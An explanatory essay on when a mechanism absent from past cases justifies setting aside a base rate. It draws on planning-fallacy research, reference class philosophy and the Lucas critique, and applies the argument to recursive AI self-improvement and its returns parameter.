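# Mechanisms missing from a reference class as grounds for setting aside its base rate

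## What a base rate is, and the argument for setting one aside

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 40 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the reference class is those 100 restaurants and the base rate of closure is 40%. Someone who knows nothing else about the next restaurant has good reason to put its chance of closing within a year at about 40%. Forecasters use base rates for questions as different as how long a building project will take and whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe.

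A common reply to such a forecast is that the new case has a cause that all the past cases lacked, so their record does not apply. This is the missing-mechanism argument. People have made it about companies and building projects, and now make it most often about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which may be able to improve or copy itself as no earlier technology could.

### The curriculum team

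*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), an article on how managers take risks, contains the standard illustration of forecasting from base rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, reprinted the passage in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007). In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement under uncertainty. After about a year, when the team had made some real progress, they discussed at a meeting how long the rest would take. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

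Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development whether he could recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and how long they had needed from this stage on. *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman's later account of the same meeting, names the expert as Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After a long silence, Fox answered that about 40% of the teams had never finished. Of the others, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Even seven years was nearly three times the longest estimate anyone at the meeting had given.

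Kahneman then asked Fox whether this team had any advantage over the others. Fox could think of none, and rated the team slightly below average in resources and potential.

Although the people at the table were experts in the logic of forecasting, they neither disputed the figures nor acted on them. The team carried on and finished the textbook about eight years later. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the book.

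The guesses of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself. The members extrapolated from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of a reference class, without modelling the case itself. The reference class was the set of earlier teams that had started from scratch, of which 40% had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox's first guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he had not connected what he knew about those teams with his own team until Kahneman asked.

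Kahneman says the inside view went so wrong because of events that nobody could have listed in advance, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Each was unlikely, but there were so many ways to lose time that some loss was nearly certain. A plan therefore leaves such events out, but past finishing times already include the delays they caused, and a forecaster can use those times without knowing what went wrong in each case.

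Kahneman calls a forecast made from the reference class alone a baseline prediction, and he allows facts about the case to change it. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess that she is as tall as the average woman there. If they then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high-school basketball team, they should raise the guess. Similarly, Fox's remark that the curriculum team was a little below average called for a forecast slightly worse than the already grim baseline.

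The story is a good illustration but poor evidence, as Kahneman admits. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case a fluke. Fox also gave them from memory, in a meeting, based on an unstated number of teams.

Both terms have since taken on other meanings. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, notes that some writers now use "outside view" to mean taking account of what other people think, or looking at a person's behaviour from a third-person standpoint. Disputes about base rates concern the original meaning.

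### What happened when students predicted their own deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides better evidence. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. They actually took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimates.

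Smaller tasks also took longer than expected. Students expected to finish school assignments in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For jobs like fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. For the school work, they were on average 74% sure of meeting the dates they had predicted, and met 37% of them.

Students who predicted that they would take longer to finish their thesis did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. So students using the inside view were good at distinguishing slow projects from fast ones, even though they predicted completion dates poorly.

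Later experiments by the same researchers tested more directly whether looking at the past would have helped. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, summarises two of them. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline, on average, but finished 1 day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said 1 day before the deadline. In the other, students who had to picture how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who simply named a date expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished 3 days before, so picturing the details made the students' forecasts less accurate without changing when they finished.

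In one of the 1994 experiments, however, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and split them into three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. They said 5.5 days and took 6.8. Before predicting, the second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but this made almost no difference. They said 5.3 days and took 6.3. The third group recalled the same history, worked out what date it implied for this exercise, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

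Connecting the past to the present task therefore removed the optimism, but it did not make individual forecasts more accurate. The typical student in all three groups was wrong by about two days, although in the third group the errors fell in both directions. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but a forecast based on that record would have been far too pessimistic for this exercise. The experiments strongly support consulting the record, but give weaker support for using it unaltered.

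When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project, 74% of their remarks concerned the project's future and 7% concerned past experience. Students also tended to blame their own late projects on temporary causes specific to those projects, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness. A student who blames last month's late essay on a printer that has since been fixed has a reason to think that essay is no guide to this one. Kahneman and Lovallo write that decision makers in general tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

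Yudkowsky drew a rule from this research in *Planning Fallacy* (2007). When a project is broadly like earlier ones, planners should ask how long those took and ignore whatever seems special about the new one. He wrote that the answer will sound hideously long but will be true.

### The argument in steps

Fox said that nothing set the curriculum team apart. Suppose he had instead said that every other team wrote its textbook from scratch, while this one only needed to translate a finished foreign textbook. Few people would then have insisted on an estimate of seven to ten years.

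1. In a reference class of past cases, a certain outcome was rare or never happened.
2. The new case has a cause, M.
3. No case in the reference class had M.
4. M bears on whether the outcome happens.
5. So forecasters should not use the reference class's rate for the new case.

In the invented example, the outcome is finishing within three years, and M is the foreign textbook. Past finishing times are useful because they include every delay the earlier teams faced, foreseen or not, but they cannot reflect the effect of something no earlier team had.

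Steps 1 and 3 are claims about the past that a historian could check. Step 2 is a claim about the new case, and may itself be a forecast if that case lies in the future. Step 4 is a claim about causes, and it requires some inside view because somebody has to explain how M would change the result. Without step 4, any new feature, even the colour of the textbook's cover, would be grounds for setting aside the base rate.

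The missing-mechanism argument also discards the base rate instead of adjusting for new information. In Kahneman's example of the tall son, the average height of women in New York stays in the calculation, and the new fact moves the estimate away from it. The five steps don't supply a number to replace the base rate, so a forecaster who accepts them still has to get an estimate from somewhere else.

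People made this argument about ordinary things long before the present debate about AI. In a 2008 passage that Yudkowsky later quoted, the economist Robin Hanson recalled the claim that the old rules did not apply to the new dotcom economy, and expected to hear similar excuses about whatever came next. Even advocates of the outside view in planning leave some room for the argument. *Looking Outside*, a strategy+business article on forecasting the cost of large projects, reports one advocate's concession that a suitable class of past projects is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. The same advocate added that most major projects use technology already tried elsewhere.

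### Inventions that could not redesign themselves

When applied to AI, the argument usually starts from the history of technology. People have invented many things, some of them very dangerous, and no invention has ended humanity, so the base rate, taken at face value, is zero. But none of those inventions could redesign itself. Engineers had to design each better steam engine, for example. An advanced AI system might do that design work itself, so that each improved system helps to build the next, and it might also copy itself. If either ability affects how much damage a technology can do, or how quickly, then the five steps lead to the conclusion that the record of past inventions should not determine the forecast.

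Yudkowsky, who in 2007 had told planners to ignore what was special about their projects, argued along these lines in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He compared a student's next assignment to one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls, because roughly the same forces are at work each time and the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. He denied that self-improving AI resembles any set of past cases this closely. For AI, he preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be weak and vague. His two positions are compatible, since the 2007 rule covered only projects broadly similar to earlier ones. The dispute is over whether AI meets that condition.

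Whether AI belongs in the same class as past technologies remains in dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually, like those of earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class, because a slow transformation can still be different in kind.

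The answer matters a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the 11 concerned participants were specialists in the subject. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant at 20%, more than 160 times as high.

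The sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about how quickly AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would acquire dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute found different starting points behind these disagreements. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

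That second starting point is also a reference class. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference-class tennis" for a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Over the eight weeks of the project, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to arguments made during the project.

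## When a missing cause makes a base rate unreliable

A base rate carries over to a new case if whatever is special about that case makes no difference to how often the outcome happens. In symbols, P(outcome | R) is the chance of the outcome in reference class R, with the bar meaning "given", and P(outcome | R and M) is the chance among members of R that also have the feature M. The base rate of R carries over to a case with M only if

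P(outcome | R and M) = P(outcome | R).

When the two sides differ, M is statistically relevant to the outcome within R, in the sense defined by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in *Statistical Explanation* (1971). Step 4 of the missing-mechanism argument holds only if M is relevant in this sense. Step 3 can be relaxed slightly to require only that nearly all the past cases lacked M.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 restaurants closed within a year. Suppose the owner of the next restaurant also owns the building and will pay no rent. If 50 of the earlier owners had also owned their buildings, a forecaster could use the closure rate among those 50 restaurants instead. But if only two had, and both of their restaurants survived, then 40 of the other 98 closed, which is 41%. The overall rate of 40% is then almost entirely a rate for restaurants that pay rent, and it would be entirely so if none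 of the earlier owners had owned their buildings.

When no past case had M, we can only estimate P(outcome | R and not M) from the record, and further study of the same record will never show whether M changes the rate. The record therefore can't settle whether to keep the base rate or drop it because of M. People on both sides need outside knowledge, in this example about how rent affects a restaurant's finances.

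A feature can be new without being relevant. In one of Salmon's examples, somebody casts a dissolving spell on table salt. The salt then dissolves in water, but so does all other salt. Even when the spell was new, the right forecast was still that the salt would dissolve. Relevance also depends on the class. In another of Salmon's examples, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills greatly reduce a woman's chance of pregnancy but have no effect on a man's. Reviewing Salmon's work, the statistician Cosma Shalizi says more generally that a variable may be irrelevant only in certain combinations with others.

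A relevant feature can also lower the chance of the outcome. A restaurant with free premises, for example, is presumably less likely to close. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how much an AI might gain by improving itself, Yudkowsky (2013) expects that the larger those gains are, the more the result will depend on what people do beforehand, for better or worse, and he does not treat rapid self-improvement as bad in itself. No invention has caused human extinction, so the recorded rate is zero and a new mechanism cannot make the true chance any lower than that. But for more common harms, such as deaths in industrial accidents, a new mechanism could make the historical rate too high as easily as too low.

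### Narrow classes and thin records

Every case has many features, and philosophers have long argued about which of them should define its reference class. This is known as the reference class problem. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Paul Thorn uses the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, a natural estimate of the chance that Flint has fleas is 5%. But Flint is also a small dog and a dachshund, and the rate may be different in each of those classes.

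Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Someone with good figures for dachshunds should therefore use those rather than figures for all dogs. Reichenbach knew that narrowness and reliability pose a conflict, because narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases to count and so makes the statistics less reliable.

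Salmon tried to improve on it by asking which features are relevant. He imagines estimating the chance that John Smith, a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, will be alive in ten years. Smith's age, job and illness each change the survival rate, so each should narrow the class, but his eye colour and licence plate number make no difference to it. Keeping only the men with even-numbered plates would discard about half of the records and gain nothing. Salmon calls a class homogeneous if nobody could split it into groups with different rates without already knowing the outcomes, and he tells forecasters to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case.

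Forecasters seldom know whether a class is homogeneous. Salmon's example is a doctor who believes that something determines which streptococcus infections respond to penicillin, but does not know what. Until somebody finds a property that splits the class, the doctor has to keep using the overall rate. By the same reasoning, a general feeling that AI is different is no reason to leave the class of past inventions. The ability to redesign itself is a definite property that does split the class, but no past invention has it. Under Salmon's rule, the forecaster would therefore have to use a class that contains only advanced AI and has no record.

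In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock says that someone who has no figures for a split in a reference class should assume it makes no difference until they learn otherwise. He supposes that 20-year-old male drivers in Maryland have a 7% chance of an accident in a year. Nobody would change the estimate for one of these drivers on learning that his girlfriend is called Martha. Yet the rules of probability alone allow the accident rate among drivers with girlfriends called Martha to be almost anything.

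Pollock defends the assumption by counting possible groups. For example, if 700 out of 10,000 drivers had an accident, then about 99% of all the possible groups of 1,000 drivers have an accident rate between 5% and 9%. In larger populations the rates cluster even more tightly. A feature that somebody picks blindly will therefore almost always mark out a group with roughly the ordinary rate. Pollock also shows that his default is equivalent to a more familiar assumption. By the rules of probability,

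P(outcome and M | R) = P(outcome | R and M) × P(M | R).

Adding M therefore leaves the rate unchanged exactly when M and the outcome are independent within R. People who work with probabilities routinely assume independence.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever invokes M, but the burden is not heavy, because people do not pick mechanisms at random. Pollock says of a simpler principle, derived in the same way, that people usually ask how two properties are connected when they already suspect a connection. His default also gives way when a forecaster knows the rate for a narrower class that contains the case and that rate differs from the broader class's. The narrower class's rate then takes precedence.

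The preference for narrow classes fails when taken to its limit, because a complete list of Flint's features describes a class with one member. As Thorn points out, the rate of fleas in that class can only be 0% or 100%, and someone would have to examine the dog to find out which. Every restaurant, building project and invention is also unique when described in enough detail, so nobody could ever use a base rate if uniqueness were a good reason to reject one.

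The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed that a vague figure for a narrow class should not displace a more precise figure for a broader class when the two are compatible. Thorn illustrates this with university degrees. Suppose a forecaster knows that 25% of Californians have a degree, but knows only that the rate among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Because 25% falls within that range, Kyburg's rule lets the forecaster use it for a southern Californian. For a class of one, the range is 0% to 100%, so it never displaces the broader class's figure. Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule keeps some base rates that should be set aside, but he agrees that uninformative figures for a narrow class should not normally override informative figures for a broad one.

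Sometimes an individual belongs to two reference classes, neither of which contains the other. Thorn imagines knowing that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for at least twelve years, and knowing nothing about how long dachshunds live, although they belong to both groups. Reichenbach would have declined to estimate the chance that Flint, a dachshund, lives that long. Thorn thinks it reasonable to say that the chance is between 40% and 60%.

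Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem remains even if we stop treating probabilities as frequencies. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to say which facts the belief should take into account. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. A restaurant's chance of closing can then have one definite value given only that it is in this town, and a different one given that it is in this town and pays no rent, without contradiction. But a person deciding whether to lend the owner money still has to choose between the two values, and the sensible choice is the one that takes the rent into account.

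People can sometimes tell that a rate will change before there are any cases to count, because they know what has kept it at its current level. The missing-mechanism argument nevertheless looks weak under the rules of Reichenbach and Kyburg, which let a narrower class overrule a broader one only if someone has figures for it. Since the argument's premise is that no past case had M, there are no such figures, and the rules would keep the base rate from past inventions.

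### The Phillips curve

The best-known example is the Phillips curve, a graph of inflation against unemployment. In the data available in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained what was wrong with using the curve this way. In Yudkowsky's summary, economists had observed the curve while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. Workers and employers expected moderate inflation and agreed wages accordingly. If prices then rose faster than expected, labour became cheaper relative to the goods it produced, and firms hired more people. But when the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment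 further, people came to expect high inflation and built it into wages, so the same amount of inflation no longer produced the extra jobs.

Here R is the set of years in which the Federal Reserve restrained inflation, and M is the decision to stop. M was absent from those years, and it mattered because it changed the expectations that had produced the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. More data from those years would have given a more precise estimate of the old trade-off without showing what would happen after the change. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps nevertheless warned in 1968 that the trade-off would not last. They had no record of the new policy's effects and relied on reasoning about how workers and firms would respond to it.

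Lucas's wider point, now called the Lucas critique, is that a pattern in past data may depend on the policy in force at the time. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model things the policy will not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out the new pattern from those.

Long historical records support him. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that the equations linking wages to unemployment and prices shifted considerably when the process behind inflation changed. The two largest shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, broke down in the late 1960s.

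However, a change in an underlying cause does not always break the pattern, at least not quickly. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed its policy to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for the shifts that Lucas's argument implies. He found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve before 1982 at the earliest, but substantial evidence that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates had changed. A forecaster who discarded every old relation in 1979 would have been right about interest rates but wrong about the Phillips curve for more than two years. Forecasters therefore have to argue the relevance of M separately for each outcome.

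### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky applies Lucas's reasoning to forecasts about technology. *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) is a dialogue between Plato and an invented opponent, who uses Christmas shopping to show why the past cases and the new one must share their causes. Someone who has finished their shopping one day before Christmas every year can expect to do so again, but they should not conclude that they will finish a textbook one day before its deadline, because different things delay textbooks.

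Plato replies that an estimate from a badly matched class can still be the best one available. If someone has only watched people sleep, their best guess for a cat is also about eight hours, but they should be less confident of it. The opponent accepts that reasoning about causes is difficult too, and says that it justifies even a tentative conclusion only when the support is extremely lopsided. But engineers reason about causes successfully when they calculate how a new bridge will behave, even if no other bridge is quite like it, because they understand the parts.

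The start-up of the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky recounts in his 2013 report, shows how well this can work. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi had his team pull a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered a pull of twelve inches and said that this time the number would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

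The earlier pulls alone would have made another levelling-off seem nearly certain. Fermi knew the last pull would be different because he understood k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The neutron level had levelled off after every pull that left k below 1, but the last pull raised k to 1.0006. A k above 1 was the cause missing from the earlier pulls, and Fermi had good reason to think it relevant before he had seen a single case. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium, so forecasts about AI should not aim for the same precision.

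Yudkowsky's main example for AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. For this example, he treats it as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn a chart on which the trend continued unchanged until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him whether the pace would stay the same once minds had that much computing power. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that the trend would continue because of such minds.

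Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes the wrong way round. Chips improve because engineers work on them, and in all the years on the chart the engineers had human brains that ran at a constant speed. Suppose instead that the researchers are computer programs running on the chips they design, and that they need 18 months of their own time for each doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5 months, and the tenth about a day. The total is

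18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months,

after which computing speed would be infinite.

Yudkowsky also writes this as a differential equation. If y is the logarithm of computing speed, y grows at a constant rate while the researchers are human. Once the researchers run on the chips, their speed multiplies that rate, so in suitable units dy/dt = e^y. For some constant c, the solution is y = −log(c − t), which goes to infinity as the time t approaches c.

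Nothing can compute infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky warns that people might well not believe the sum as a quantitative estimate. Progress might not follow a curve of this shape even before it reached physical limits. The date also depends on arbitrary details. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously rather than after each full doubling, the same assumptions would lead to infinite speed in about 26 months instead of 36. He keeps the calculation's qualitative prediction that chips would improve much faster than the old trend if the researchers could use each improvement to speed up their own thinking.

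In 2008 he had called this kind of forecast the "weak inside view", meaning a prediction that things should speed up at some point, without a new doubling time. He was willing to prefer it to a trend line only if it rested on a deeper cause of the trend and the evidence was lopsided. He did not object to extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, since human engineers would be designing the chips throughout. He also admitted that he could not easily think of a historical case where the two methods had conflicted, so he had no track record for his preference.

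In the case of Moore's law, Yudkowsky gives a strong argument that faster researchers would make some difference, but it doesn't establish how much. He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people. They would get through 18 months of thought in about 47 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still take 18 months to produce the next chip. The size of the difference depends on what else limits progress, and fast thinkers may still have to wait for experiments and factories.

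Each improvement may also be harder than the one before. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty might grow as fast as the researchers' ability, which would preserve the old pace. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research. He also imagines a critic objecting that nobody has measured this "difficulty", whereas anyone can count transistors. Hanson himself objected more generally that new abstractions should prove useful on familiar matters before anyone relies on them for the distant future. Later work on AI software has tried to measure the balance between effort and difficulty with a returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

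The mechanism is also partly present in the record. As Yudkowsky notes, engineers already needed computers to design the processors of 2013, the largest of which had more than two billion transistors. The historical pace of 18 months therefore included computers' help in improving computers. But the record has no period in which computers did all of the research. The more a mechanism was present in past cases, the more their base rate already reflects its effect, and the less reason there is to expect a sharp break.

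### What remains of the base rate

Even someone who is convinced that M matters may not be sure that it will operate in the new case. The invented curriculum team might have a foreign textbook to translate but fail to get permission from its publisher. In that event the team would be back in the position of all the earlier teams, and their record would apply to it again. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by weighting them:

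P(outcome) = P(M operates) × P(outcome | M operates) + P(M does not operate) × base rate.

The base rate belongs in the last term because it came from cases without M. Using it there assumes that the new case is otherwise similar to the past ones in relevant respects. The fifth step of the missing-mechanism argument, that forecasters should not use the base rate, is therefore too strong unless M is certain to operate. Otherwise, the base rate still counts in the forecast, with a weight equal to the probability that M does not operate.

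Take some invented numbers for a catastrophe from a new technology. The base rate is 0.1%, there is a 10% chance that M will operate, and if it does the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10% × 20% + 90% × 0.1% = 2% + 0.09% = 2.09%.

Almost all of this forecast comes from the 2%. If the base rate were ten times lower, the forecast would be 2.01%, and if it were ten times higher, 2.9%. The forecast depends much more on the other two numbers. Cutting the chance that M operates from 10% to 1% reduces it to about 0.3%, and so does cutting the chance of catastrophe given M from 20% to 2%. Historical research that lowered the estimated base rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would change the forecast by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

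Base rates have more influence when the outcome is common. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new restaurant's owner will pay no rent, and that restaurants without rent have a 10% chance of closing within a year. With the old base rate of 40%, the new restaurant's chance of closing is 5% + 20% = 25%. With a base rate of 4%, the chance would be 5% + 2% = 7%. In this case the record of earlier restaurants is still well worth studying, even though the new one may have an advantage that none of them had.

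The formula also helps to locate disagreements, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's project between the median sceptic's 0.12% and the median concerned participant's 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that both accepted a base rate of 0.1%. To reach 0.12%, a sceptic who gave M a 10% chance of operating would have to think that M would raise the risk of catastrophe to only 0.3%. A sceptic who thought that M would raise the risk to 20% would have to put its chance of operating at about 1 in 1,000. To reach 20%, the concerned participant would have to give M at least about a 20% chance of operating, even if M were certain to cause a catastrophe when it operated.

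## Recursive self-improvement as the missing mechanism

People who set aside the record of past technologies when forecasting AI most often cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes them better at producing the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a still better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

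Good's premises imply that the second machine would be better than the first, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to design. If the first machine needed a year to make a 10% improvement, and the second needed two years to make a 5% improvement, the result would not be an explosion.

Recent versions of the argument replace Good's single machine with automated research. AI systems suggest changes to how a company trains its models, write the code, run experiments on the company's chips and interpret the results. The company trains a new model with the changes that worked, and the new model takes over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concerns such a loop running on a fixed stock of chips, so all progress has to come from better software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is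 Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

### Older loops

Weaker kinds of feedback have existed for a long time. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a chip can run, and programmers often use a compiler to compile its own next version. If the new version generates faster programs, it can make itself faster by compiling its own code. But this works only once, because compiling it again produces an identical program. Any further gain requires a new idea from a programmer.

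Chip designers likewise use software that runs on earlier chips. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had his laboratory use its own tools to build better ones, a method he called bootstrapping. Science as a whole also feeds back on itself. Discoveries in optics, for example, led to better microscopes, which led to more discoveries.

In all these cases, as with Moore's law, the improvements depended on human researchers, whose thinking got no faster. The number of researchers did grow, mainly because companies and governments paid for more of them.

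Human population growth was an older feedback loop that did speed itself up, with people as both input and output. Davidson and colleagues explain that a larger population could farm more land and also find better ways to farm it, so doubling the number of people eventually more than doubled the food supply. World population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration has since ended because families in most of the world chose to have fewer children.

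The third step of the missing-mechanism argument is that no past case had the new cause. This is therefore false if the cause is feedback in general, but much closer to true if the cause is an invention that does the research on its own successor, because no compiler or steam engine did that.

### When a loop speeds itself up

A loop of this kind can still slow down. Forethought gives the example of an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of AIs only doubles.

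If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, for a total of no more than eight months. As with Yudkowsky's sum for Moore's law, nobody should believe in the infinite progress at the end of the eight months. But progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find, as long as they get harder more slowly than the workforce grows.

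Economists describe the same race with an equation for the level of a technology, here the level of AI software, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ.

R is the amount of research going on at a given time. The exponent λ measures how much is gained by having more researchers at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

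(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) · R^λ.

In this equation, a self-improving AI differs from a past technology only in what drives R. For past technologies R depended on how many researchers people hired. If R grows by a steady few per cent a year, A settles into steady growth as well, which is one explanation of why technologies often follow smooth trends for decades. But when AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software level doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as

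A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises over time only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns parameter from the earlier discussion of Moore's law. The threshold at r = 1 is like the one at k = 1 in Fermi's reactor, except that Fermi had measured k.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and so multiplies the time until the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). If λ = 1, then β = 1/r. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.7, it takes about 35% more. If the first doubling takes a month, the later ones take the following times:

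| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Tenth | 440 days | 30 days | 11 days |

AI does all of the research in every column, so Good's loop exists in all of them. Progress keeps accelerating only at r = 1.2, and that acceleration is the break with the past that the missing-mechanism argument depends on. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings would still take only about ten months and multiply the software level by 32. Forethought compares this very roughly to a year's improvement in the leading AI systems of early 2025, including gains from more and better chips. But the improvement would start from systems that could already replace AI researchers, and progress would slow considerably after those five doublings.

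High returns are not enough either. Forethought cites estimates that r has been about 7 for computing hardware in the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Both are far above the threshold of 1, yet chips improved at a fairly steady pace because a better chip did not do the next round of research. A compiler that compiles itself is a closed loop, but it has almost no returns after the first round. A closed loop combined with an r above 1 is the mechanism that might make the old trends useless.

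### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before automated research exists, because human research counts as input too. They only need to know how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r was about 1.5.

Forethought relies most on an image recognition study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, and research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.6 for reducing the data AI needs to learn by trial and error,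 and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

A cruder estimate of r covers algorithms of all kinds. The median kind of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns against taking this figure too seriously.

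These studies measure efficiency, which means doing the same task with less computing power. They miss improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, and most of the value of entirely new abilities. Forethought judges that each omission could understate the result by up to another factor of two, so its best guess is roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the data come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, whereas the loop has to run on a fixed amount.

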